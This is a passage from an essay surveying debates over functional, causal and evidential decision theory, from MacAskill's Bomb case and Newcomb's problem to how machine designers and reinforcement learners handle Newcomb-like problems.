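Most people find it much easier to accept paying the driver than burning to death. MacAskill can explain this without giving up his principle, because he thinks it is good to be a person who pays, even if paying is irrational. Paying one's debts also seems decent, and a hitchhiker who cares about that thinks she gets something for her $1,000. Bomb removes these considerations, which makes it a cleaner test of FDT than the hitchhiker case. Vaniver's bet is fairly clean too, and the losing act there costs only a dollar. Someone who would pay that dollar but wouldn't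 take Left needs to explain why the size of the loss matters when it is already factored into the policy.

### Procreation

Schwarz's strangest case has no predictor. A man is deciding whether to have children, and knows they would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, his father might well have had none, and the man wouldn't exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist. So if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable, while a causalist in his place has none and is happy.

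A commenter, artifax, objected that such a family couldn't get started. Each man has a child because his own father faced the same choice. If you go back far enough, you reach an ancestor whose father never faced it, and who therefore had no reason to make himself miserable by having a child. That would be a contradiction if every son had to choose as his father did. Schwarz replied that he never meant the connection to be perfect, and that he couldn't see even a meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

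There may be a sense in which FDT wins here, but it is an odd one. Among men who exist, the childless ones are happier. A defender of FDT would have to include the sons who were never born, and say that they did worse than the miserable fathers. The man's own preferences support this, since he prefers misery to not existing. But counting people who don't exist among the losers is much stranger than counting people who found an empty box.

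Bentham's Bulldog has a related case, in which a predictor puts everyone to sleep. The predictor wakes only the people he predicts will cut off one of their legs thirty years later for no benefit. He is right 99.9% of the time, so people who would do it have a 99.9% chance of waking up, compared with 0.1% for people who wouldn't. Cutting off the leg is the better policy even if losing it takes away 99% of what makes waking up worthwhile. But when the time comes, you have already been awake for thirty years, and cutting off your leg can't make it any more certain that you woke up.

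omnizoid's *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* recounts an earlier argument about a similar case, in which Heighn defended cutting off your legs. Heighn argued that your decision procedure makes the choice both in you and in the predictor's model of you. Heighn is right that the two choices will almost certainly match. But the predictor finished with his model decades ago, so a critic will ask why you should still choose as though your choice determined what the model did.

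### Who is winning?

The principle that rational agents should win doesn't settle Bomb, because both sides can say they are winning. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* points out that among people who face a visible bomb, followers of CDT and EDT survive and followers of FDT don't. Defenders of FDT would instead compare everyone the predictor has ever examined, and in that group, those who would take Left are nearly always $100 better off.

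Yudkowsky's writing on winning supports both answers. If rationality is "systematized winning", one unlucky result doesn't discredit a good method, and taking Left fails only once in a trillion trillion cases. But he also held that a rational agent never envies someone else's mere choice. Suppose an FDT agent and a causalist each have a bomb in the left-hand box. The causalist pays $100 to take Right and survives, while the FDT agent takes Left and burns. Rachel could say that she envied Irene's options, but the FDT agent can't say that about the causalist, because they have the same options. She envies only his choice of Right, which she could have made herself.

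She might reply that she doesn't envy his *policy*, which costs people $100 nearly every time. The no-envy principle would then apply to policies, not acts, and Rachel could reasonably ask why Yudkowsky applied it to her act. Yudkowsky also warned against following a way of reasoning for its own sake when it doesn't get results. FDT does get results on average, but only in cases other than the one the woman with the bomb is in.

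So you can't apply the criterion of winning to Bomb until you decide when to start counting payoffs. If you start before the forecast, Left wins, and if you start when you see the bomb, Right wins. You use the first starting point if you score policies by their expected value beforehand, and the second if you accept Guaranteed Payoffs. Like MacAskill, Bentham's Bulldog therefore thinks that saying FDT gets the most utility begs the question. He adds that a predictor might give $1 million to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which would leave FDT agents poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares can exclude that example because it pays people for what they would do in a different problem, but they can't exclude Bomb on those grounds.

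### The arguments of 2025 and 2026

People have been answering MacAskill's post since 2019. In August 2025, a writer on LessWrong attributed many criticisms of FDT to confusion about problems like Newcomb's. Bentham's Bulldog renewed the criticism in June 2026, arguing that FDT gives terrible advice and also that, strictly speaking, it gives none.

His second objection is about predictors who don't run an exact copy of the agent. An FDT agent then has to work out what the predictor's algorithm would have done if her own had given a different output. The two algorithms are different pieces of mathematics, and he doesn't think there is any fact about how one would change if, impossibly, the other did.

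She could instead use ordinary evidence and ask what she would expect the predictor to do if she learned that her own algorithm takes both boxes. But learning that her algorithm smokes would also be evidence that she has the lesion, so she would have to give up smoking, and FDT was supposed to let her smoke. Counting only the evidence about other algorithms doesn't help either. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a program that checks whether someone has the lesion and, if they do, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. That program is an algorithm whose behavior is correlated with the person's own, so the evidence about it would still count against smoking.

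In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill had raised a similar problem. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor bases her prediction only on your nationality. She isn't modelling your algorithm, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, because the appeal of one-boxing never depended on how the predictor makes her prediction. Several commenters would take both boxes, since leaving the $1,000 behind doesn't change your nationality.

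In July 2026, a defender of FDT proposed a "pragmatic" version that does not require the agent to suppose anything impossible. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. She then looks for processes that match her own decision-making, using the methods programmers use to tell whether two pieces of code do the same thing. If she finds a likely match and can benefit from it, she chooses as though she controlled both the matching process and her own decision, allowing for the chance that she is wrong about the match. Otherwise she follows CDT. In Newcomb's problem, she therefore takes one box if the predictor simulates her, and both if it goes by her nationality or her genes.

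This answers much of the second charge, because an agent can look for a match without a general theory of when two algorithms are the same. It also means that two agents facing the same predictor may choose differently because one is better at finding matches. But it doesn't change the answer in Bomb, where a simulation that saw the bomb is about as good a match as possible.

The same writer defended that answer by comparing the predictor to criminals who hold a company's data to ransom. A failed attack costs them money, so they attack only the companies they expect to pay. A company that would refuse is almost always left alone, and if the criminals misjudge it, it loses its data by following a policy that is still good. Refusing does seem sensible there, but real companies expect to meet more criminals, which gives them a further reason to refuse. MacAskill ruled out that kind of reason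 by making you the last person in the universe.

Others have also suggested treating these problems as games. Nicolas Macé describes a perfect predictor as a second player who sees the agent's move and makes the best response to it. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a correspondent guesses that game theorists would get the right answer to such problems if given enough detail. If so, FDT would clarify the game, and its rivals wouldn't be wrong about how to choose.

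This helps show why a policy can be worth having even though it sometimes loses. But the first player in Macé's game can't take her move back, whereas in Bomb you haven't yet taken a box. Taking Left also breaks game theory's usual rule, which Demski drops, that a policy must still be the best one at every later point. So the disagreement about Bomb also arises in game theory, where people have long argued about whether to carry out a threat that has failed.

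### Keeping faith with your past self

Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, tries to end the stalemate by letting each side keep most of what it wants. He first revises Bomb to remove the ambiguity that Dai found. In his version, the right-hand box will cover your living room in glitter that takes hours to clean up, and the predictor has predicted what you would do if you saw a bomb in Left.

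Everyone agrees that you should precommit to taking Left if you get the chance before the forecast. Schmied suggests making one general commitment now, which he calls the "great commitment", to do whatever it would have been good to precommit to. This would cover even situations you had never thought of, whereas McClennen's resolute chooser is bound only by resolutions she has already made about a particular plan. You would then act almost exactly as FDT recommends. You could still agree with MacAskill that taking Left is irrational, and say you are doing it out of loyalty to your past self.

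To make this believable, Schmied writes out the thoughts of someone facing the bomb. She panics, works out what she would have committed to, and curses the predictor for predicting her choice wrongly. She lunges for the glitter, but stops with her hand inches away because she can't betray herself. After an hour thinking about her life, she takes Left. Schmied compares her commitment to telling yourself at night to get up early, which can get you out of bed even if you don't feel like it. He admits we don't know whether anyone could keep a commitment like this when their life was at stake.

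The story makes her choice easier to understand, but it leaves unclear what she wants. She says she would hate herself if she took Right. If she would rather burn than live with that, then taking Left is best by her own preferences, and CDT recommends it too. Schwarz similarly argues that a blackmail victim who is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in can rationally refuse to pay. But if she doesn't care about loyalty, Schmied still has to explain why she should burn for it.

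Schmied says it is good by definition to commit yourself to whatever it would be good to have committed to. That may be true, but you can make this commitment without knowing what it covers, and he leaves the question of what it covers for further research. One reader asked whether he had just bound himself to demand $9 whenever he had to split $10 with somebody. If the other person had made the same commitment, both could end up with nothing.

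Dai objected that Schmied was giving up the argument over what "rational" means to make FDT's advice easier to accept. Dai cares more about the meaning of the word than about the advice, and he doesn't want to concede that we should make our future selves irrational until we have ruled out a more elegant account, on which we should do what is rational at all times. Schmied answered that rationality might have two sides, choosing well and keeping commitments. He also said that he doesn't think commitment theory is ultimately right. He sees it as a way to get people to accept the smaller claims before arguing about the deeper ones.

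If rationality does have two sides, they conflict in Bomb. The woman in Schmied's story knows that Right is the better choice and that Left would keep her commitment, but she still has to decide which matters more.

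## How often does the disagreement affect real choices?

Nobody will ever face MacAskill's Bomb case, because nobody can predict people with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion. If the theories disagreed only in such cases, you could decide whether to vote or keep a promise without having a view on which theory is right.

Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argued that familiar choices can't show which theory is right, because EDT and CDT recommend the same acts in normal circumstances. An act is usually good news because of what it causes. Studying is a sign that you will pass the exam mainly because it helps you pass, so both theories recommend it. He rejected CDT for theoretical reasons instead, such as its complexity and what he saw as an arbitrary bias about time.

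Schwarz writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Newcomb's problem practically never arises in worlds like ours. Even people who faced it might not consult a decision theory. MacAskill relies on rules of thumb, and says in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that even when he calculates an expected value, he leaves out most of the possible acts and states of the world because including them all would take years. Two people who keep their promises out of habit will behave alike, even if they would choose differently in Newcomb's problem.

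### Why causal reasoners keep promises

CDT can recommend against cheating, because it counts every effect of an act, and cheating has many. Suppose a grocer lets you pay at the end of each month, and you owe $100. The arrangement is worth $20 a month to you and will end if you cheat. If you would otherwise go on shopping there for more than five months, keeping the $100 loses you money, so CDT recommends paying. If the grocer would also warn other shops about you, CDT gives you a reason to pay even if you never plan to come back.

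The first of these reasons can disappear if everyone knows which month will be the last. She has no arrangement left to protect that month, so the grocer won't trust her. That makes the month before it the last one that matters, and so on back to the beginning. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* applies results about repeated games to Newcomb's problem and concludes that you should take one box if the game repeats an indefinite number of times and both boxes if you play once, which may be why both answers attract people. For a causal theorist, though, repetition matters only if the predictor learns from her choices, because then taking one box today can cause tomorrow's box to be full. If all the forecasts come from a single brain scan years ago, she should take both boxes every time.

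Someone who cares about other people may not need these incentives. Schwarz imagines that the police have arrested a woman and her clone. If both stay silent, they get a year each, and if both confess, they get five years each. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish causal theorist confesses. But if she minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own, she looks at the total. If the clone stays silent, her own silence makes the total 2 years instead of 10. If the clone confesses, the total is 10 years either way. Staying silent therefore can't make the total worse and may make it much better.

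Schwarz thinks evolution could have made us cooperate by giving us motives like this rather than a different decision theory. Pride can likewise make people refuse to pay blackmail. He concedes that in a world like ours, purely selfish people might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT.

So people's cooperation is weak evidence about which theory they follow. The theories differ only where some correlation remains after the agent has counted all the effects of her act and everything she cares about.

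### How accurate must a predictor be?

The leftover correlation can be very weak. Call the hidden prize M and the visible prize T. Suppose the predictor is right about a fraction *a* of the people who take one box and a fraction *b* of the people who take both. Their average winnings are:

One box: *a* × M

Two boxes: (1 − *b*) × M + T

One-boxers do better when the first amount is larger than the second. Dividing by M and rearranging gives:

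(*a* + *b*) ÷ 2 > 1/2 + T ÷ (2 × M)

The left side is the predictor's average accuracy for the two kinds of people. It has to exceed one half by more than the visible prize divided by twice the hidden prize. With a visible prize of $1,000 and a hidden prize of $1,000,000, the threshold is 50.05%. If the visible prize were $500,000, the predictor would need to be right more than 75% of the time, and if the two prizes were equal, even a perfect predictor wouldn't be accurate enough.

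Above this threshold, EDT recommends taking one box, while CDT recommends taking both at any accuracy. Gallow's review, *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, uses a predictor who is right only 60% of the time. With the standard prizes, one-boxers would average $600,000 and two-boxers $401,000. The predictor wouldn't have to know much about you. MacAskill suggests that she might paint the visible box green because green is your favourite colour and you will struggle to leave the box behind.

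In 2026, a writer who couldn't remember publishing anything about Newcomb's problem asked three language models what he would do if he faced it. All three predicted that he would take one box, which is what he says he would do. Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance at 80%, citing his involvement in the effective altruism and rationalist communities, where one-boxing is popular, and a link he had once posted to a discussion of FDT. ChatGPT put the chance at 70–80%. Gemini cited a blog post that he had never written.

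This doesn't show that the models could run the game. A model that predicted one box for everybody would be right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so its average accuracy across the two groups would be 50%, just below the threshold. A model also has to recognize some two-boxers, and the writer tested the models on only one person, who wasn't a two-boxer. Still, the threshold is only 50.05%, and a program that can guess people's views from their online posts may well exceed it. It is less clear whether that would matter to an FDT agent, because guessing from the people someone associates with is a lot like guessing from their nationality.

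### Prisoners and voters

You can also face Newcomb's problem without anybody trying to predict you. Lewis (1979) shows this in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* by changing the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. You and another person can each take $1,000. If you leave yours, the other person gets $1,000,000, and if she leaves hers, you do. Whatever she does, you are $1,000 better off taking the money, but if you both take it, neither of you gets the $1,000,000.

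In Newcomb's problem, you get the million only if the predictor expects you to leave the $1,000, whereas here you get it only if the other person leaves hers. Lewis argues that this difference isn't essential. The predictor doesn't have to make her forecast in advance, as long as you can't affect it. She doesn't have to make one at all if the million depends on some process whose result could have served as a forecast. An ideal process would put a copy of you in the same situation and see what it does. Another person in your position is a very rough copy, but with these prizes that person's choice only has to match yours slightly more often than chance.

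Lewis claimed that Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are the same problem. He was answering people who refused to learn anything from cases as strange as Newcomb's. He wrote that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life," and he would take the $1,000 however alike the two people in the dilemma were. José Luis Bermúdez has challenged Lewis's claim, and *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) defends it.

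In many real dilemmas, though, the theories will agree, because they disagree only when your choice is strong enough evidence of the other person's. Suppose 70% of people leave the money and your choice gives you no further evidence about hers. You then have a 70% chance of the million whatever you do, so EDT also recommends taking the $1,000. If the chance were 72% when you leave your money and 68% when you take it, EDT would recommend leaving it. With Lewis's prizes, any gap of more than a tenth of a percentage point is enough for EDT to recommend this.

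Most people face less lopsided stakes. In Schwarz's example, a selfish evidentialist would stay silent only if she thought her clone would match her choice more than about 71% of the time. That is easy to believe of a clone but much harder of a stranger. Lewis points out that if the other person isn't similar enough, everyone agrees you should not stay silent.

An election involves the same kind of choice with many more players. According to Gallow, Ahmed suggests that people who vote for the sake of the result face Newcomb's problem every time they vote. Your vote will almost certainly not decide the election, but if you vote, people like you are probably voting too, which is good news for your candidate.

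Some people seem to act for the sake of good news. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) had 38 students hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. They told some students that tolerating the cold longer after exercise was a sign of good health, and told others the opposite. The students' tolerance shifted in whichever direction would be good news, though holding out longer couldn't make their hearts healthier. Quattrone and Tversky thought people may vote for a similar reason, and called this the voter's illusion.

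Even so, a causal theorist can have a good reason to vote. Suppose she thinks the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people, and that her vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding the result. Her vote is then worth $3,000 to the public on average, which easily justifies an hour of her time if she cares about other people as much as herself. An evidentialist with the same values would vote too.

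If the voter is selfish, or the result isn't in doubt, the causal reason to vote mostly disappears. An evidentialist might still vote, but only if her decision gives her enough evidence about what other people will do. She has already seen the polls and knows how strongly people like her feel, so her decision may not add much. And whatever leads her to vote may also lead the other candidate's supporters to vote.

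### A driver who reads faces

In Parfit's hitchhiker, EDT and CDT recommend the same choice, and FDT and UDT recommend a different one. Suppose the driver judges from people's faces whether they will pay him the $1,000 when they reach town. He is right with probability *p* about both payers and non-payers, and the hitchhiker values her life at $1,000,000.

If she would pay: *p* × $999,000

If she wouldn't pay: (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000

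A hitchhiker who would pay does better on average if the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time. This threshold is slightly lower than in Newcomb's problem, because she gives up the $1,000 only if he rescues her.

Once she reaches town, she knows that she has survived, so paying won't cause her rescue or give her further evidence of it. A selfish hitchhiker therefore keeps the money under both CDT and EDT. She pays under UDT, and also under FDT if her expression depends on how she would decide in town. Paying is pointless if the driver just trusts people with freckles.

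In real life, the hitchhiker could sign a contract. She might also feel ashamed of cheating the man who saved her, or worry that people would hear about it. CDT and EDT count all of these as reasons to pay, so they disagree with FDT only if she is selfish, can't commit herself to paying and has no reputation to protect. In that case, she would benefit from becoming more honest while she is still in the desert, and CDT recommends that she try. But if she can't change before the driver looks at her, she will probably die, whereas someone who already followed FDT would probably be rescued.

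### The tickle defence

Unlike Schwarz, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that realistic versions of Newcomb's problem are plentiful. Some of its examples are medical and resemble the smoking lesion problem.

The tickle defence says that people who notice their craving have already had the bad news. Suppose that 80% of people who crave cigarettes have the lesion, and that it leads to smoking only by causing the craving. Then among people with the craving, those who resist are just as likely to have the lesion as those who smoke. Since cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it, someone who notices the craving should think she has a 79.4% chance of cancer. Lighting a cigarette doesn't change this:

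P(cancer | craving and smoking) = P(cancer | craving and not smoking)

Philosophers say that the craving "screens off" the smoking, so under EDT she can smoke.

Ellery Eells extended this idea in the early 1980s. If you choose rationally, your choice comes from your beliefs and desires, and any earlier cause affects it through them. If you know what you believe and want, your choice gives you no further evidence about a prediction based on the same causes. An evidentialist who knows this much about themselves would take both boxes. Bermúdez similarly argues that in realistic cases you can get any readily available information about the prediction before you choose, so EDT and CDT will agree.

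This argument requires people to know themselves very well. Lewis objected that some people don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't choose by them, and that a theory should advise those people too. Horwich added that you might know your beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce your choice, so your choice could still surprise you. Eells responded with a version of the argument in which the agent keeps learning about herself as she deliberates. The philosopher Howard Sobel replied that this doesn't make the theories agree in every case, and that even when EDT gives the right advice, it does so for the wrong reason.

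Simon Huttegger has since worked out the idea in a mathematical model of deliberation that leads the evidentialist to take both boxes. He acknowledges that the theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more about how you decide than you do. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) argues that his method needs more questionable assumptions to make the theories agree about the man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo.

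EDT also has trouble when an agent knows too much about herself. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an evidentialist who is certain that she will take $1 when she could have $100. Because she gives taking the $100 zero probability, she can't work out how likely anything is given that she takes it, so she takes the $1. The tickle defence therefore works best for someone who knows what she wants but hasn't yet worked out what she will do.

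People generally notice their cravings, so many patients are in roughly this position, and medical cases probably divide the theories less often than they seem to. Gallow gives a harder example. Some Calvinists believe that God decided long ago who would be saved, and that resisting temptation is a sign of being among them. A Calvinist who believes this can't change God's decision, but each time she resists, she gets evidence that she will be saved. The tickle defence would help her only if she could get that evidence from her feelings before she acted.

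### Betting on both theories

Someone who can't decide between EDT and CDT still has to act when the two theories disagree. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, argue that if she cares about other people, she should usually do what EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be true.

In their example, a box contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. A second, closed box contains ten doses if a 99% accurate predictor expected you to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. An evidentialist expects to save 9.9 lives by taking only the closed box and 1.1 by taking both, a difference of 8.8 lives. A causal theorist thinks taking both saves one more life than taking only the closed box.

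MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating this like any other uncertainty and weighting each difference by how likely you think the theory is to be true. If you give EDT a 20% chance and CDT 80%:

In favour of one box: 0.2 × 8.8 = 1.76 lives

In favour of both boxes: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 lives

So one-boxing is the better choice. The two choices break even when you give EDT a little over a 10% chance of being right, and below that two-boxing is better. At 1%, one-boxing scores 0.088 and two-boxing scores 0.99, which is 11.25 times as much.

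But the universe is probably very large, and other people, now or in the far future, may face similar choices and reason as you do. Your taking one box is evidence that they will too, and that they will save more lives. This raises the stakes under EDT but not under CDT, because your choice has no effect on them. If your taking one box makes it just 1% more likely that each of them will too, 1,025 of them are enough to outweigh your 99% confidence in CDT. The argument applies to altruists because a selfish person gains nothing when strangers find more medicine.

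The paper also argues that people's choices already depend on the stakes. Suppose the closed box may hold a million life-saving doses and the visible box holds a stick of gum. Hardly anyone would want to risk a million lives for gum, so taking only the closed box seems right. Now suppose the visible box holds a million doses, and the closed box holds either nothing or a million doses and some gum. Leaving the visible doses behind seems reckless, although EDT still recommends it. In a study by the authors and others, people were more likely to take only the closed box when more was at stake according to EDT.

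The wager can also favour CDT. Suppose you have an evil twin who always makes the same choice as you and uses his winnings to undo your good work. If his prizes are half the size of yours, he halves the stakes under EDT but doesn't change them under CDT. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be a striking coincidence if good and evil twins cancelled out across a vast population. But unless you have some idea which kind is more common, your choice gives you no evidence about whether the total result will be good or bad. MacAskill and colleagues assume that most people who make decisions the way you do will be doing good when you are.

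An infinite universe makes the wager stronger and harder to state. It would contain infinitely many people like you, who would save infinitely many lives whether they took one box or two. One way to compare the outcomes is to count the lives saved in larger and larger regions around you. By this method, one-boxing eventually wins if you give EDT any nonzero credence. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) also mentions that any nonzero credence might be enough. But counting by region can rank one world above another when the same people live the same lives in both and only their locations differ, which is hard to accept.

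The main objection is that you need a reason to weigh the theories by their stakes rather than follow the one you think is most likely to be true. If you followed the most likely theory, at 99% confidence in CDT you would take both boxes. If you aren't sure which of these rules is right, you need a further rule for choosing between them, and you may be unsure about that one too. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume that it has a solution. They offer a reason to want one. Suppose you could pay $5 for a book from the future that proves which decision theory is correct. If you should do whatever the correct theory recommends, the book is a waste of money, because under either theory you would do better to keep the $5 and choose correctly without it. But refusing to spend $5 to find out seems reckless when ten lives are at stake.

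## Which decision procedure should a designer give a machine?

A programmer has to settle beforehand how her program will choose, often in situations she can't foresee, whereas a person undecided between two theories can weigh them again each time she makes a choice. Results seem the natural standard for the programmer to use. People judge a chess program by the games it wins, without asking whether its moves were rational in some further sense. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines an engineer who wants to build an agent that gets as much utility as possible over its lifetime, and asks which decision rule she should pick.

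Causal theorists can accept this standard, because writing a program is an act, and its effects include what predictors do after they study the program. A designer who would take both boxes herself might therefore build a machine that takes one. Schwarz adds that this reasoning needn't lead her to choose FDT. If somebody were going to give FDT machines only bad options, she would be wise to build something else. So she needs to know which problems her machine will face.

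### Copies, simulations and source code

Programs meet Newcomb-like problems more often than people do, because a company can run thousands of copies of one program, test how it responds to a situation before the situation arises, or read its code. Choosing at random doesn't protect the program much. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues pointed out in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021) that anyone with a program's code can run it repeatedly and estimate how often it takes each option.

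*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes Newcomb-like problems as arising when there are "several approximately you-shaped pieces in the world." If one piece is an exact copy of a machine, the machine might reasonably treat the copy's choice as its own. It is much less clear how the machine should treat an older version of its program or someone's rough mental model of it.

You can even reward a program for what it would have done in a different situation. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which, after every action, the environment simulates the agent with the same history, except that all its past rewards were zero. The real agent gains 1 point if the simulated agent acts the same way and loses 1 point otherwise, so it earns points by ignoring its past rewards. But if it works this out from those rewards, the simulated agent,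 which has seen only zeros, has no reason to reach the same conclusion, and the two may act differently.

Bell and colleagues also describe an ordinary case, a self-driving car. You could test whether it should drive carefully by having it choose a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving will probably look better because it leads to fewer accidents. But if thousands of these cars drive carefully every day, people learn that the cars will always give way and start cutting them off. Human drivers have reportedly bullied timid self-driving cars in this way. The experiment misses this reaction because it measures the effects of individual careful acts, while the company is choosing a policy that other people can learn about. Most of what happens to the car still depends only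 on what it does, so the problem is only partly Newcomb-like.

### A causal machine that rewrites itself

A machine that can change its own code can replace the decision theory its designer gave it. Suppose a machine that uses causal decision theory starts running on Monday, and on Wednesday it will play Newcomb's problem twice, against different predictors. One predictor studied the machine on Sunday and has already either filled her box or left it empty. The other will study it on Tuesday. Both are right 99% of the time, and the Sunday predictor took into account that the machine might rewrite itself.

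| What the machine does on Wednesday | Average from Sunday's predictor | Average from Tuesday's predictor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes both boxes in both games | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| Takes one box only in the Tuesday predictor's game | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Takes one box in both games | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

On Monday, the machine can still affect what the Tuesday predictor will find. If it rewrites itself to take one box in her game, she will probably fill the box, so by causal standards the change is worth $979,000. It can't affect the Sunday predictor's box, so in that game it still prefers to take both. So by its own standards, the machine should write the program in the middle row, even though machines that follow the bottom row end up with almost twice as much money.

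People on LessWrong call this kind of program "son-of-CDT", meaning the successor that a causal agent would write for itself. It would pay Parfit's driver if he read its code after Monday's rewrite, but not if he read it earlier. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would cooperate with a copy made on Tuesday, because the rewrite affected both of them, but would betray a copy made on Sunday.

An FDT machine would take one box in both games without rewriting itself, as long as both predictors modelled its decision procedure.

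The designer can also get the results in the bottom row without believing in FDT. If she writes the program on Saturday, both predictors will study what she has written, so she has a causal reason to make the program take one box in both games. She would face the machine's difficulty only if a predictor had filled a box on Friday, after guessing from her papers what she would build. A causal designer would then build a machine that takes both boxes in that predictor's game.

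Leaving the rewriting to the machine is risky for another reason. If a designer installs CDT and lets the machine change its own code, it will soon stop using CDT, and anything she has proved about its behavior may no longer hold.

### Changing what the machine wants

Schwarz would keep CDT and make the machine care about others. He thinks evolution could have made people cooperate in the same way, and he recommends Skyrms's book *Evolution of the Social Contract* for a fuller version of the idea.

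Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can pay 1 point to give the other 2.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 each | You lose 1, other gets 2 |
| You defect | You get 2, other loses 1 |  0 each |

A selfish causal machine defects, because it loses a point by cooperating whatever the other player does. But cooperating also gives the other player two points. If the machine values each of those points at a fraction *w* of its own, cooperating is worth 2*w* − 1, which is positive when *w* is more than one half. A causal machine that cares this much about the other player's points will cooperate with any player, whether or not that player is a copy of it.

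The drawback is that the machine will keep sacrificing its own payoff for a stranger who always defects, and will do the same where nobody is predicting or copying anything. An FDT machine cooperates only where it thinks its choice and the other player's are linked. A company that sells a digital assistant presumably wants it to care about its user, not about the assistant on the other side of a negotiation.

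Pride could protect a machine from blackmail, as it can protect a person, but only if the machine really has it. If a blackmailer misjudges the machine and demands $1, it will refuse to pay and let its owner be ruined, exactly as an FDT machine would. The refusal may be rational given the machine's desires, but that may not console the owner, who doesn't share them.

MacAskill's advice to use rules of thumb that suit your surroundings works for machines too. A designer could have a trading program refuse all threats and keep all its agreements. She can test such rules, and they take almost no computation to run. But they stop working when the surroundings change. Refusing threats helps only if the people making them respond to refusals, and it is purely harmful against somebody who threatens everyone.

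### Programs that read each other

If two programs can read each other's code before they choose, even selfish designers can get them to cooperate. Suppose you and a rival each submit a program to play the game above, and you submit this one:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If your rival submits the same text, both programs cooperate and you each get 1. If she submits anything else, yours defects and she gets at most 0. So neither of you can gain by switching to another program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this a "program equilibrium" in 2004. The argument is entirely causal, because what you write affects what your rival's program does when it reads yours.

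Matching the text exactly is fragile, because if your rival's program does the same thing but has an extra space in it, both programs defect. Your program could instead simulate the other program and copy its move, but if the other program does the same, the simulations never end. You can fix this by having your program cooperate 1% of the time without simulating anything, and otherwise simulate the other program playing against it and copy the result. Two such programs will go through about a hundred layers of simulation on average before reaching one that cooperates without simulating, and each layer above then copies that move. Against a program that always defects, yours cooperates 1% of the time, so the defector averages 0.02 points, when it could have had 1 by cooperating.

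But a program that reads its opponent's code and then makes the best reply is easy to exploit. Suppose two companies' cars keep meeting on a narrow bridge. The car that goes first gets 3 points and the one that waits gets 1, but if neither waits, they crash and each loses 100. If one company publishes code that never waits, the other company's best reply is to wait every time. The second company would have done better by publishing such code first. Each company therefore has a reason to commit to never waiting before it sees what the other is doing, but if both do so, the cars crash.

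People call this a commitment race. Each agent is under pressure to commit as early as possible, when it knows least. Updateless agents don't avoid the problem, because two of them may have started with incompatible policies. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at MIRI and at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Demski calls the choice of starting beliefs a basic problem for UDT. He asks how much of its knowledge an agent should ignore, and whether realistic agents have a single set of starting beliefs.

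Committing conditionally helps somewhat. A car could go first unless the other car's code would make it go first too, in which case they toss a coin. But both companies have to accept the coin toss as fair, and a company whose cars are carrying patients to hospital might not.

### What reinforcement learning selects

So far, we have assumed that the designer writes the rule herself, but most modern AI systems get their behaviour from training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that were followed by high rewards. This looks like Yudkowsky's advice put into practice. Training reinforces whatever wins, regardless of the arguments for it, so you might expect it to produce one-boxers.

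Bell and colleagues found that it often won't. They studied learners that keep an estimate of how much reward each act brings, and mostly choose the act with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the visible box is worth 5 and the closed box may be worth 10. The predictor knows how likely the learner is to take one box, and fills the closed box with the same probability. If that probability is *p*, the average rewards are:

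One box: 10*p*

Two boxes: 10*p* + 5

Average for the whole policy: *p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*

The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10 each time. But whatever the learner's current policy, it earns 5 more when it takes both boxes than when it takes one. It therefore takes both boxes more often, which lowers *p*, and it ends up earning 5 each time.

Their theorem generalizes this. They call a policy "strongly ratifiable" if every act it leads to is the best available, given that the agent is following that policy. Suppose a learner's estimates become accurate and it comes to choose the act with the highest estimate nearly all the time. If its policy settles, it must settle on a strongly ratifiable one. In their Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is always taking both boxes.

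Sometimes the learner never settles on a policy. In Death in Damascus, going to each city half the time is both ratifiable and the best you can do. A learner that always has a favourite city and only occasionally tries the other can't do that. Another kind of learner chooses more randomly at first and gradually becomes less random. In simulations of a version where death in Aleppo is less bad, it usually found the best policy if its randomness decreased slowly enough. But it kept changing its policy in a game of rock-paper-scissors where a loss is ten times as bad as a win is good and the opponent chooses each move with the same probabilities as the learner.

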